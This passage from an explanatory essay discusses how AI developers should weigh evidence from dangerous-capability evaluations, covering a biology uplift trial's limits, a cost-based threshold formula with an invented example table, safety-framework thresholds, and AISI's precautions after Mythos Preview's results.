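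The trial also provides little evidence about other users or later systems. An expert might benefit more than a novice, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes with DNA. A real project would be harder in other ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models with high written scores in mid-2025 did not greatly increase novices' completion rates in the trial, but a later model with a similar score could provide more or less practical help.

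### When a missed warning costs more than a false alarm

If a written test suggests that a model is dangerous but the model gives little practical help, the developer may needlessly delay a useful product or refuse legitimate researchers. If the test misses a real danger, people could die. A developer should therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need for an ordinary forecast.

Suppose a missed warning costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Acting has a lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means:

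*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed warning is as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when danger is more likely than not. If a missed warning is 99 times as bad, it should act when the probability of danger is above 1%. Hong and colleagues' interval from the biology trial leaves a 2.5% chance that models multiply success on a typical task by more than 2.62. A developer that considers such an increase dangerous should act on that chance if its cutoff is 1%, but not if its cutoff is 10%.

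The same reasoning affects where a developer sets the threshold on a proxy. In an invented example, ten of a hundred models are dangerous, and a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Test score that triggers an alarm | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a missed warning costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 5 | 9 | 85 |
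| Low | 1 | 30 | 31 | 50 |

The low threshold is worse when both kinds of error are equally harmful and better when missed warnings are much more harmful than false alarms, even though 30 of its 39 alarms are false. In practice, developers don't know the numbers in such a table. Howe could count false alarms by training small models that were unable to learn the target ability, but biology evaluators have no comparable set of models known to be harmless despite high test scores.

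Developers' safety frameworks don't necessarily specify which test score should prompt action. Under one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an AI system crosses the threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction if it would enable a non-expert to make and use such a weapon reliably, and if its help goes well beyond what other public tools provide. Hong and colleagues' comparison with internet users measures that kind of additional help, though on harmless tasks. A written test doesn't measure this help, so a developer that relies on one still has to decide which score is high enough to act on. Setting that score low lets the developer take precautions without waiting months for a trial.

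The right threshold also depends on the precaution. AISI responded to Mythos Preview's results by urging organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, although it didn't know whether the model could attack well-defended networks. These measures also protect against human attackers, so they are worthwhile even if the warning is false. Withholding a model from everyone needs stronger evidence, because defenders use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
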